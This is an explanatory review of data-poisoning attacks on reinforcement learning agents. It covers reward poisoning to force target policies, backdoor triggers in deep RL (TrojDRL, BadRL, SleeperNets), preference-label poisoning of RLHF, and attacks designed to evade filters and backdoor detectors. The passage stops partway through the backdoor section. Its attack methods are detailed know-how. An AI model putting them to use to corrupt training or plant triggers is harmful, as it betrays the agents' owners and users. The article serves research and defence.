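# Poisoned training data in reinforcement learning: attacks, defences and how the defences hold up

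## How reinforcement learning agents learn, and what a poisoner can change

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and collecting numerical rewards. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots, recommendation systems and driving software, and to fit large language models to human preferences. The agent infers the correct behaviour from rewards, observations and recorded experience, so anyone who can alter these can alter what it learns. Poisoning means altering them deliberately to change what the agent learns. The poisoner might be a user who leaves dishonest ratings, or an intruder on the machine where training runs.

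Defences include filters for suspicious data, learning algorithms that tolerate some corruption, mathematical guarantees, and tools that search a trained agent for hidden behaviour. How well each works depends heavily on what the attacker knows and can access.

### The learning problem in miniature

The standard model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), usually with later rewards discounted. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

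*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a task small enough to follow by hand, with five states in a row. The agent can step left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to step right in every state. The attacker wants the agent to keep stepping into the wall when it is in the leftmost state.

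A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a policy afterwards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the last step, into the goal, gives a total reward of 1. In the leftmost state, the Q-values under the best policy are then about 0.46 for going right and about 0.31 for going left. Going left has the lower value because hitting the wall gives a reward of −0.1 and delays all later rewards by one step.

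An agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, one of the oldest RL algorithms, it keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state; the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket contains a new estimate of the action's value, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. The term δ is the attacker's change to the reward, which is zero in unpoisoned training. The agent receives only the sum r + δ, so it cannot tell the two apart.

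Say α is 0.1, the agent has already learned the correct values, and the attacker adds 1 to the reward whenever the agent hits the wall. The first bump raises the estimate for going left from 0.31 to 0.41. The second raises it to 0.50, and the agent now rates going left into the wall above going right towards the way out. If the attacker stops there, three bumps with the true reward bring the estimate for going left back to just below the one for going right. So a poisoner has to decide how long to keep adding false rewards as well as how large each one should be.

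Real tasks have far too many states for a table, so deep RL uses a neural network to estimate Q-values or produce the policy directly. Training still depends on rewards.

### Online learning, offline learning and finished agents

An online agent learns while it acts, so its current policy determines what data it collects next. In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, typically a list of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, without interacting with the environment. The usual motivation is medicine, where hospitals have many records of how doctors treated patients, and letting an untrained program experiment on people would be unacceptable.

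It isn't obvious whether online or offline learning is easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues consider the offline problem easier because the attacker has all the data at once and doesn't have to adapt the attack as data arrives. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a difficulty for the offline attacker. False rewards can steer an online agent away from good actions, so that it never learns how well they work. A fixed dataset still contains the good actions however the attacker changes the rewards, and most offline algorithms stay close to behaviour that the dataset covers.

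Poisoning also differs from attacks on a finished agent because it changes the agent's policy. Someone who changes a few pixels in a video game frame can make a trained agent choose a bad move, but the policy stays the same, and the agent plays normally again on the next clean frame.

### What an attacker can alter, and to what end

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks on deep RL by five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. During training, most of these correspond to terms in the update rule above. Rewards are the most exposed, because in many applications outsiders supply them. A recommender's reward, for example, may be a click or a purchase, which any customer can make dishonestly. False observations corrupt s or s′, so the agent credits the wrong state. An attacker can alter transitions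 by changing where an action actually leads, for instance by placing objects in the scene or controlling another agent in it. The attacker can also force the agent to take an action it did not choose, or leave the episode alone and falsify the record of what the agent did.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) study the second way in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker edits the stored trajectory (the sequence of states, actions and rewards) after an episode ends and before the agent trains on it, so the agent learns from actions it never took. Offline datasets can be edited in the same way. The attacker in *CS-GBA* (2026) rewrites the states, actions and rewards of selected records without touching the training process.

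Language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) give a poisoner another target, the preference data. People compare pairs of responses, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish an attacker who flips some of these preference labels from one who adds new comparisons. Flipping is more limited, since the attacker can only reverse existing comparisons. Its effects are also harder to predict because each label is binary and shapes the policy only indirectly.

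Attackers' aims fall into three groups. The first is to lower the return, so that the agent learns its task badly or not at all. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies this case. The second is to force a target policy, which is behaviour the attacker has picked in advance, like the walk into the wall. The third is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it.

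The boundaries are not sharp. Demontis and colleagues also describe attackers who force a target policy only in a few rare situations, such as when a yellow car crosses the road. The result looks much like a backdoor, but a backdoor works only if someone can show the finished agent its trigger, while here the attacker doesn't have to show the agent anything.

### Budgets

An attacker who can change all of an agent's training data can teach it any behaviour, so a claim about an attack or a defence means little without a limit on the attacker. Researchers call this limit the budget and state it in several ways.

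| Measure | What it counts | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per step | The biggest absolute value of δ at any step | Zhang and colleagues; both reward-poisoning studies led by Xu |
| Total change | The sum of the absolute values of δ over all of training or the whole dataset | Xu and colleagues, for offline RL |
| Corrupted steps | The number of steps at which δ is not zero | Xu and colleagues, for online RL |
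| Poisoning rate | The share of steps, trajectories or labels that the attacker alters | *CS-GBA*, for example at most 5% of records; Rathbun and colleagues |
| Flipped labels | The number of preference labels reversed | Yang and colleagues |

Each measure reflects a way the attacker could be caught. In their offline study, Xu and colleagues limit the largest change because one extreme reward looks suspicious, and the total change because many slightly odd rewards would make the dataset look unreliable. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) also use the total. They count a task as attackable only if the attacker can impose the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

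How an attack's size is measured can change the result. The short technical report *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) compared two attackers on a simulated walking robot. The first had the same limit for every record it altered. The second had a single budget for the whole dataset and used most of it on the records with the largest temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's current estimate and the new one in the brackets of the update rule. An agent trained with one common offline algorithm scored 3,718 on clean data, 929 under the first attacker and 681 under the second. The second attacker did more damage in 27 of 28 such comparisons. A defence that withstands a given change per record may therefore still fail against the same effort spread unevenly.

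Small poisoning rates deserve suspicion because the rate alone can understate how much an attack changes the training data. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) reports a backdoor attack that needed to poison as little as 0.0006% of training steps in a bitcoin-trading task, but the attack could also insert rewards of any size. A later paper by Rathbun and colleagues limited the same attack to rewards within the task's natural range and let it poison 0.3% of steps. Its success rate in the Atari game Q\*bert fell from 100% to 55.6%.

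### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. Zhang and colleagues describe one who knows the task and the learning algorithm, and reads the agent's Q-table at every step. Real attackers seldom have this much access, but assuming they do gives defenders a worst case to plan for. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the agent's internals, and a grey-box attacker knows some of them and may train a substitute agent to practise attacks on.

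Papers use the labels loosely. In the online study by Xu and colleagues, the black-box attacker knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment behaves, and sees only the current state, action and reward. *CS-GBA* also uses "black-box" for an attacker with full access to the dataset. Even the SleeperNets attacker, who needs no advance knowledge of the task, must first break into the computer that trains the agent.

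### Measuring a backdoor

A lower return is easy to measure, but measuring a backdoor takes two numbers because the attacker has two conflicting goals. The first number is the attack success rate, which is how often the agent takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present. To measure it for SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues ran an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation in it and computed the probability that the agent would choose the target action. The second number is the return without the trigger, which they divided by the return of an agent trained on clean data. If this ratio is far below 100%, the victim will notice that something is wrong and probably won't deploy the agent.

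Comparisons with earlier attacks show why an attack should be judged on both its success rate and the return the agent keeps. In a car-racing game, a version of TrojDRL succeeded 73% of the time, but the agent kept only 26.6% of its normal return. In a motorway-merging task, a version of BadRL left the return intact but succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

An attack can have a high success rate without doing much harm. Attacks on agents playing the Atari game Breakout easily reach 100% success when the target action is to do nothing. Rathbun and colleagues suspect this is because a player can often stand still without penalty.

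The same pair of numbers applies to defences. One that removes the backdoor and ruins the agent has not helped anybody.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on poisoning use "adaptive" in two unrelated senses. Zhang and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the false reward depends on the agent's current Q-table as well as on the current state and action. "Learner-aware" is a clearer name for this. Such an attack follows the agent's progress and can alter rewards most where the agent's preferred action is about to change. It need not involve a defence, whereas the other sense of "adaptive" refers to attacks designed to get around one.

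The other meaning of "adaptive" comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and staying within the agreed limits on the attacker. An attacker who is adaptive in this sense may poison a dataset once and never look at the agent again, whereas a learner-aware attacker may know nothing about the filter that will discard the false rewards.

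We learn much about a defence only by testing it against an attacker who adapts to it. A defence is meant to withstand every attack within some budget, and the attacker chooses which one to use. Existing attacks were tuned against older defences or none, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, and may fail against a new defence for reasons an attacker could easily fix.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed how much more damage poisoning can do to ordinary classifiers when the attack is designed around the defence. They protected the training data with common filters for anomalous points. Existing attacks, which took no account of the filters, were ineffective, but attacks designed to evade them raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% with just 3% poisoned data.

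Backdoor detectors can also fail against attackers who adapt to them. One well-known detector, STRIP, flags inputs by the entropy of the model's predictions, roughly how spread out they are. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), STRIP is effective against standard attacks, but an adaptive attacker can shape the entropy of triggered inputs so that they are hard to tell from clean ones.

A weak adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all of them, so each attack had to be tuned to its defence. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but a failed attack doesn't show that the defence works, because the tester may have lacked skill or patience. A certificate avoids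 this problem by proving that no poisoning within a stated budget can change a given action or lower the return below a given value, though certificates exist only for some methods and budgets.

### How often defences face such a test

In the broadest count, published in November 2025, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025, *SoK*) reviewed 183 papers proposing backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. They write in the introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know the mechanism, but they also report that researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defences, with roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. More than seventy papers had no such test. Abad and colleagues add that considering an adaptive attacker does not by itself establish that a defence works,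 and the thirteen broken defences support this point.

Other common practices in these papers also make the defences look better. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image collections. At AI conferences, about 65% reported the attack success rate but only 48% reported accuracy on clean inputs, so many readers could not tell how much the defence reduced that accuracy. Abad and colleagues then reran a selection of defences. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million images, only one kept the attack success rate near zero while preserving useful accuracy. The rest either left the backdoor working or made the model too inaccurate to be useful. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they concede probably made several look worse than they are.

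The review covers machine learning in general, and most of the work it counts concerns image classifiers, so its percentages can't be carried over to RL. The limited evidence on RL comes from people who build attacks, and it is not encouraging. In their online study, Xu and colleagues describe a robust deep RL algorithm that its designers had tested by flipping rewards, which turned out to be a weak attack. Two years later, the offline study found that designers of robust algorithms were still testing against random corruption, such as reversing the sign of a random share of the rewards. An attack that made good policies look bad and bad ones look good did far more damage.

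## Changing rewards to force a chosen policy

To make an agent learn a target policy, an attacker has to make that policy look better than every alternative. Large enough false rewards can usually do this. It is harder to determine how small the changes can be, how long the attack takes, and whether some tasks can be attacked only with large changes or over a long time.

### The smallest change that works

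Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, worked out the smallest change for offline RL. Their victim keeps a table. It averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and computes the best policy for the resulting model of the task. The attacker holds the dataset, knows how the victim learns, and may change any recorded reward but nothing else. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

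minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Here r⁰ is the list of original rewards, r is the poisoned list, and π†(s) is the action the target policy prescribes in state s. The Q-values are those the victim will compute from r. The double bars stand for the size of the change, which the attacker can measure as the largest single change, the total, or the square root of the summed squares. The margin ε is a small positive number that ensures a smallest change exists. Without it, the attacker could always make the change slightly smaller and still keep the target policy ahead.

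Q-values are normally nonlinear in the rewards, because each one contains a maximum over the next actions. But if the target action has to be best in every state, that maximum is the value of the target action, and the Q-values become linear in the rewards. The problem is then convex, so standard software can find the attack that changes the rewards least. A solution exists for every target policy, because any policy is best under some set of rewards.

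One of their examples has two states and two actions. Staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent always to move, and wants moving to be worth at least 1 more than staying. Measured by summed squares, the smallest change that achieves this swaps the two rewards and leaves the transitions alone. Staying then earns 0 and is worth 9, while moving earns 1 and is worth 10.

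How much an attacker must change the rewards depends mainly on how bad the target policy is. Let D be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best other action beats the target action on clean data, plus the margin. Ma and colleagues proved that in the attack that changes the rewards least, the largest change to any single reward lies between (1 − γ)D/2 and (1 + γ)D/2. In the two-state example D is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the swap changes each reward by 1. An attacker can compute D before altering anything and so knows roughly how large the changes must be. A defender who knows that attackers minimise the change can try to work backwards to the true rewards, a defence that belongs with the filters discussed later.

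Some learners cannot learn every policy. Ma and colleagues' second victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for machines whose state changes linearly. Its actions are always a linear function of the state, and only some linear functions are optimal for a cost of the required form. The attacker therefore has to choose a cost function first and use its optimal policy as the target.

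### How far false rewards can move a Q-value

For online agents, Zhang and colleagues capped the attacker's change to any one reward at Δ and asked which values of Δ are enough to force a chosen policy.

Their first result shows that the damage is limited. Suppose two hypothetical agents start with the victim's table and go through the same states and actions, but one receives every true reward plus Δ and the other every true reward minus Δ. The victim's reward always lies between theirs. In a Q-learning update, raising the reward or the next state's estimate never lowers the new estimate, so each entry in the victim's table stays between the matching entries in the other two tables at every step.

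Those two agents use ordinary Q-learning on tasks that never change, so their Q-tables converge. An extra Δ at every step adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), to each Q-value. The victim's Q-values therefore end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones, however the attacker varies the false rewards. The proof assumes the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

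To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker must close the gap between their Q-values. Pushing one up and the other down by the full Δ/(1 − γ) closes a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent eventually learns the correct policy despite the attack. To force a particular target policy, the attacker must succeed in every state where the target matters, so a second threshold depends on the largest gap. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times that gap, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place, though the agent may still not settle on the correct policy.

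Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that changes no reward by more than Δ. They raised the Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowered those of the other actions by the same amount, and calculated which rewards would produce the new Q-values. The attack succeeds whenever Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest amount by which another action's original Q-value exceeds the target action's in any state.

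The size of the gap between the thresholds is easiest to see in a task with one state. Suppose the task has two actions that both lead back to that state, γ is 0.9, and the better action's Q-value is higher by 1.

| Change allowed per step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Every attack fails in the end |
| Above 0.5 | A constant attack can succeed |
| Above 0.95 | The general theorem guarantees a successful attack |

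Both actions have the same future, so the whole gap of 1 comes from the immediate reward. Lowering one reward and raising the other by slightly more than 0.5 each reverses the order, which gives the middle row. The lower threshold of 0.05 is cautious because it allows for an attacker who moves the two Q-values in opposite directions by ten times Δ, whereas in this task larger future rewards raise both Q-values together. The upper threshold is loose because it comes from one particular construction. Zhang and colleagues point out that a program published by Huang and Zhu in 2019 finds the smallest fixed attack.

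In the five-state corridor of the previous section, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks limited to 0.1 still worked, which confirms that an attacker does not need to reach the upper threshold.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders should design rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones. This helps only if the limit on how much the attacker can change rewards is fixed in absolute terms. Multiplying all rewards by ten achieves nothing against an attacker who can do the same to the false rewards.

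### Why following the learner saves time

A fixed attack adds the same false reward whenever the agent takes a given action in a given state. It may eventually succeed but take far too long. In the corridor, the attacker wants the agent to bump into the wall at the left end and to walk right everywhere else. Once the agent has learned to walk right, it rarely visits the left end, where it still has to learn to bump into the wall. If it explores at random on 10% of its steps, it moves left about once in twenty steps. Each extra state in the corridor then multiplies the expected time to reach the left end by about 19.

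A learner-aware attacker reads the agent's Q-table and can steer the agent to the states where it must learn the target action. The attack that Zhang and colleagues designed works on one target state at a time. It first uses false rewards to make the agent prefer the shortest route to that state. When the agent arrives and chooses an action, the attacker sets the reward just high or low enough to give the target action the highest Q-value. The attacker then moves to the next state without undoing what the agent has already learned.

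The attack begins with the states farthest from the start, because an agent that has already learned to go right in the second state from the left can no longer pass through it on the way to the wall.

The learner-aware attack was much faster. Over 100,000 steps, a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 left the agent with a policy the attacker didn't want for about 9,430 steps. That figure fell to about 30 for the learner-aware attack with a limit of 1, and to 13 for a version that Zhang and colleagues refined with a second RL program. The limits differ, so the comparison is inexact, but raising the limit improved the best fixed attacks only slightly. The advantage disappeared at a limit of 0.1, so knowing the learner's state helps mainly when the attacker can also make large changes to the rewards.

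Zhang and colleagues then varied the length of the corridor from 3 to 12 states. The time needed for the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with length, while the time for the learner-aware attacks grew linearly. Their proof guarantees polynomial time for a learner-aware attack only if Δ is large enough that the attack never reaches its limit and the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states. Each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, a ratio of 20 for this agent. For fixed attacks, they proved that exponential time is enough, but not that it is always necessary, so the evidence that these attacks are slow comes partly from the experiments.

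The agents in those experiments also had a constant learning rate of 0.9. At that rate, one false reward almost replaces the old estimate, which helps an attacker who wants to change the agent's choice of action in a single visit. The constant rate also violates the thresholds' assumption that the learning rate shrinks over time. The attack would presumably take longer against an agent that learned more slowly.

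Learner-aware poisoning does not need a target policy. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes an attack on a deep RL controller for wireless communication in which the attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm. When the agent's estimates show that it is doing well, the attacker flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it, so that good actions look harmful.

### Attacks whose cost must level off

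A limit on the change per step lets the attacker keep altering rewards indefinitely. Much of the later theory instead limits the total change and requires it to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. A successful attacker gets the target policy in nearly every episode, so raising the target action's reward even slightly each time the agent takes it would make the total grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The attacker therefore has to leave that reward alone and lower the rewards of the other actions. In the one-state task above, this doubles the necessary change to the other action's reward, from just over 0.5 to just over 1.

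Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such an attack can be impossible if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has two states and two-step episodes, and the attacker wants the agent to stay in whichever state it is in. Staying earns a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, while moving earns 1.

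An agent that starts in state 1 and obeys the attacker receives 0.25 twice, for a total of 0.5. If it moves to state 2 instead, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for the move, but not less. The agent then stays in state 2, as the attacker wants it to do there, and collects the true reward of 0.6. Disobeying once is worth at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 for obeying, so the agent learns to disobey even if the attacker knows everything about the task.

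The impossibility depends on the limited range of rewards. If the attacker may report any number, a sufficiently negative reward for moving is enough. Rangi and colleagues credit Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) with showing that an attacker who knows the task can then force any target policy by changing the rewards by a total of order √T, where T measures the length of training. Rangi and colleagues extended this to an attacker who starts with no knowledge of rewards or transitions. Their attacker estimates only the rewards and makes the penalty for each action that departs from the target policy large enough to outweigh the most future reward that action could lead to. These penalties are larger than necessary, but learning the transitions first would require a much larger total change to the rewards.

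Even when rewards must stay within the limited range, an attacker who can also replace the agent's actions regains full control. Whenever the agent tries something other than the target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. To the agent, the alternative appears to earn nothing and to lead to the same next states as the target action. The total corruption is again of order √T, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the task. No attack can succeed against every good learner with substantially less corruption, because one robust algorithm withstands any total corruption that grows more slowly than √T.

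Checking that rewards are within their natural range is therefore worthwhile, although it does not make every task safe. Rangi and colleagues proved that an attacker who changes only rewards cannot force certain target policies, but they did not say how to recognise those policies.

### Which tasks resist a cheap attack

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for a broader class of tasks called linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of d numerical features, φ(s, a). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. A task with a table of states and actions is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

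The test asks how large a margin the attacker can create by replacing the true weights θ with false weights θ†, chosen separately for each step of an episode:

maximise ε, subject to

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ† = φ(s, π†(s))·θ
3. ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

Conditions 1 and 2 apply in every state that the target policy visits. Condition 1 makes the target action better than every other action by at least ε under the false rewards. Condition 2 keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the attacker alters no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. Condition 3 keeps the false weights within the size allowed for true ones. The problem is convex, and a computer can solve it efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

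If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can force the target policy with a total amount of reward tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, no attack can do so against every learner that performs well on clean data, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task intrinsically robust. In the counterexample by Rangi and colleagues, the largest possible ε is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

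This kind of robustness can arise because features link the rewards of different actions. Suppose a one-step task has a single feature, equal to 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other action, and θ is 0.6. The true rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. Condition 2 fixes the target action's reward at 0.3, so θ† must also be 0.6. The other action's reward therefore stays at 0.6, and the best margin is −0.3.

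An attacker could still report a reward of 0 whenever the agent tries the better action. But the agent fits one weight to all its data, and nearly all the data would come from the target action, where the rewards are unaltered. The fitted weight would therefore keep returning to about 0.6. The agent would then infer that the better action is worth 0.6 and try it again, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying its reward.

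Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove their negative result for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs that was not designed to withstand poisoning, so the agent needs no special defence. They argue that if an attack could succeed against LSVI-UCB with little total change to the rewards, the agent's estimates would give a solution to the convex program, which in this case has none.

The word "intrinsic" is a little too strong, because the robustness depends on the agent generalising through the shared features. In the one-feature task, an agent that kept a separate average for each action would treat the reports of 0 as accurate and settle on the target action, with little tampering by the attacker.

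### Testing the prediction

Real control tasks are not linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first used a method called CTRL to learn features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control problems and a small grid world, FrozenLake. Because training is random, different runs on the same task gave different features, and the convex program classed some of the resulting versions as vulnerable and others as robust. They repeated the runs until they had 100 of each for every task.

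The target policies were easy to recognise. The Half-Cheetah, a running robot, had to run backwards, and the car in MountainCar had to climb the wrong hill. The pendulum had to stay at a right angle instead of upright, and the agent in FrozenLake had to miss its goal. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers checked whether the cost had levelled off and whether the agent showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of cases that matched the prediction.

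| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: behaviour learned | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, and slightly better for vulnerable cases than for robust ones. In 7% to 12% of the robust cases, the agent learned the attacker's behaviour anyway. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out success only when the total change to the rewards is small. The check on that total was also crude. It compared the running total with a straight line fitted to the start of training, so an attack would count as levelling off even if its total kept growing at a lower but steady rate.

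The results are weaker evidence about the original tasks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that their test predicts attacks in the original environments, but they also state that the theory doesn't guarantee this. The second statement is safer, because the test gave both verdicts for the same Half-Cheetah task. Its verdict therefore describes the learned features rather than the task. The researchers stopped training early to collect enough versions of each kind, and they note that the features become more alike as training converges. Fully trained features might almost always get the same verdict.

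Errors in the features are a serious problem for the same reason. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, the researchers added noise to the inputs of the convex program and counted how often the verdict changed. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict. Noise in the rewards barely affected clear cases, but at the highest level it reduced agreement with the original verdict to 60% for tasks near the boundary. Even small amounts of noise in the features often reversed the verdict, and a defender would have to learn the features from data.

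The definition of success is also strict, because the target action must be the best one at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. An attacker who would accept nearly the same behaviour might succeed in a task that the test classifies as robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to allow a set of acceptable actions in each state, but only if all the resulting policies visit the same states.

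### Attackers who know little

The convex program requires knowledge of the task, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a black-box attack with two stages. In the first stage, the attacker uses false rewards to draw the agent towards the target policy and records the true rewards the agent earns there. In the second, the attacker uses these records to estimate how tempting the other actions are and sets fixed penalties for them.

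The total cost grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. This bound grows more slowly than T but much faster than √T. The proof assumes that the agent's later learning recovers from the first stage at a stated rate. If the procedure classifies a task as not attackable, that means only that it found no attack of this kind.

In deep RL the true Q-values are usually unknown, so nobody can calculate the thresholds exactly. Researchers in deep RL have mostly built attacks and measured the damage. Yang and colleagues group the online attack by Xu, Zeng and Singh with several others in which the attacker has to learn how to attack by interacting with the task.

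The Policy Contrast Attack, an offline attack by Xu, Gumaste and Singh, makes good policies look bad and bad ones look good. Wu and colleagues class it as a general black-box attack, so the attacker does not need to know which offline algorithm will use the data.

Both of these attacks aim to lower the return. In 2025 Xu and Singh published a black-box attack that forces online deep RL agents to adopt a target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own attack. Xu and Singh evaluate such an attack by three measures: the average distance between the agent's actions and the target actions, the total change to the rewards, and the largest single change. Partial success counts under the first measure, which is often more realistic in continuous control, since a car that steers almost as the attacker wanted may still leave the road.

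## Planting a hidden trigger during training

An agent with a forced target policy misbehaves in every episode, so its owner has a fair chance of noticing before deployment. A backdoored agent gives no such warning, because it is meant to perform normally when the trigger is absent. When the trigger is present, the attacker wants the agent to carry out the planted behaviour whatever the consequences.

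These aims are largely compatible, because the trigger is usually something that ordinary training never produces, such as a checkerboard of 6 by 6 pixels at the edge of a game screen, although some attacks use an opponent's moves instead. The original task contains no screens with the checkerboard, so in principle the agent can learn any response to them without behaving differently elsewhere. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) proved that some policy achieves both aims exactly, provided that triggered observations never occur naturally and that each state the attacker targets has a single best action.

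A few altered steps can be enough because the agent generalises. The altered steps all contain the checkerboard, and in all of them the target action earns the highest reward, so a neural network can learn one rule from a small number of examples, whereas an agent that used a table would have to learn about every triggered state separately. The network still learns the task from the unaltered steps, which often make up more than 99.9% of all training steps.

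The proof doesn't guarantee that a given learner will find such a policy. Clean and triggered screens pass through the same network, so too much poisoned data disturbs normal play. With too little, the agent never learns the trigger or soon forgets it. The attacks published since 2019 are mostly designed to make each altered step more effective.

### Fixed rewards at chosen moments

Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues published TrojDRL, one of the earliest backdoor attacks on deep RL, in 2019. On a small share of training steps, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. In a stronger version, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action on some of these steps. Without forcing, an agent that already plays well would seldom try a target action that is a bad move, so it would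 seldom receive the +1.

TrojDRL spreads its altered steps evenly over training. Cui and colleagues considered this wasteful, since many moments in a game hardly matter. A wrong move at the start of Breakout, for example, costs the player nothing. They gave each state an attack value, the amount the agent would lose by taking the target action there:

V_A(s) = Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a†)

Here Q\* is the Q-value under the best policy, π\*(s) is the best action and a† is the target action. The BadRL attacker poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far, and uses the same rule after training to decide when to show the trigger. Calculating attack values requires the Q-values of the clean task, so the attacker must first learn them in a simulator of that task. For self-driving cars, Cui and colleagues suggest that attackers could collect the data they need with their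 own vehicle.

Cui and colleagues also searched for a trigger pattern that would survive training. Ordinary training can erase the link between the trigger and the target action, because nearly every update comes from clean data. They therefore looked for a pattern that makes updates from triggered observations resemble those from clean ones, so that training on the task also strengthens the backdoor.

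In tests on four Atari games, BadRL poisoned only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps and had a 100% attack success rate in every game. TrojDRL, run at about a tenth of the poisoning rate its designers had used, reached 99.4% in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three games. BadRL also did more harm with fewer triggers. In Breakout, it cut the agent's return by 85% with the trigger shown on 0.47% of steps, while TrojDRL cut it by 3% with the trigger shown on 1.04% of steps.

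It is less clear that BadRL's results came from choosing states where the target action does most harm. Rathbun and colleagues later ran BadRL with a fixed trigger instead of a tuned one, and it had a lower success rate than TrojDRL in all six of their tasks. They suspect that the target action is also hardest to teach in those states.

### Cancelling the future

TrojDRL and BadRL use a false reward of either +c or −c, with the same constant c in every state they poison. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues used two small MDPs to show that no constant, however large, works for every task.

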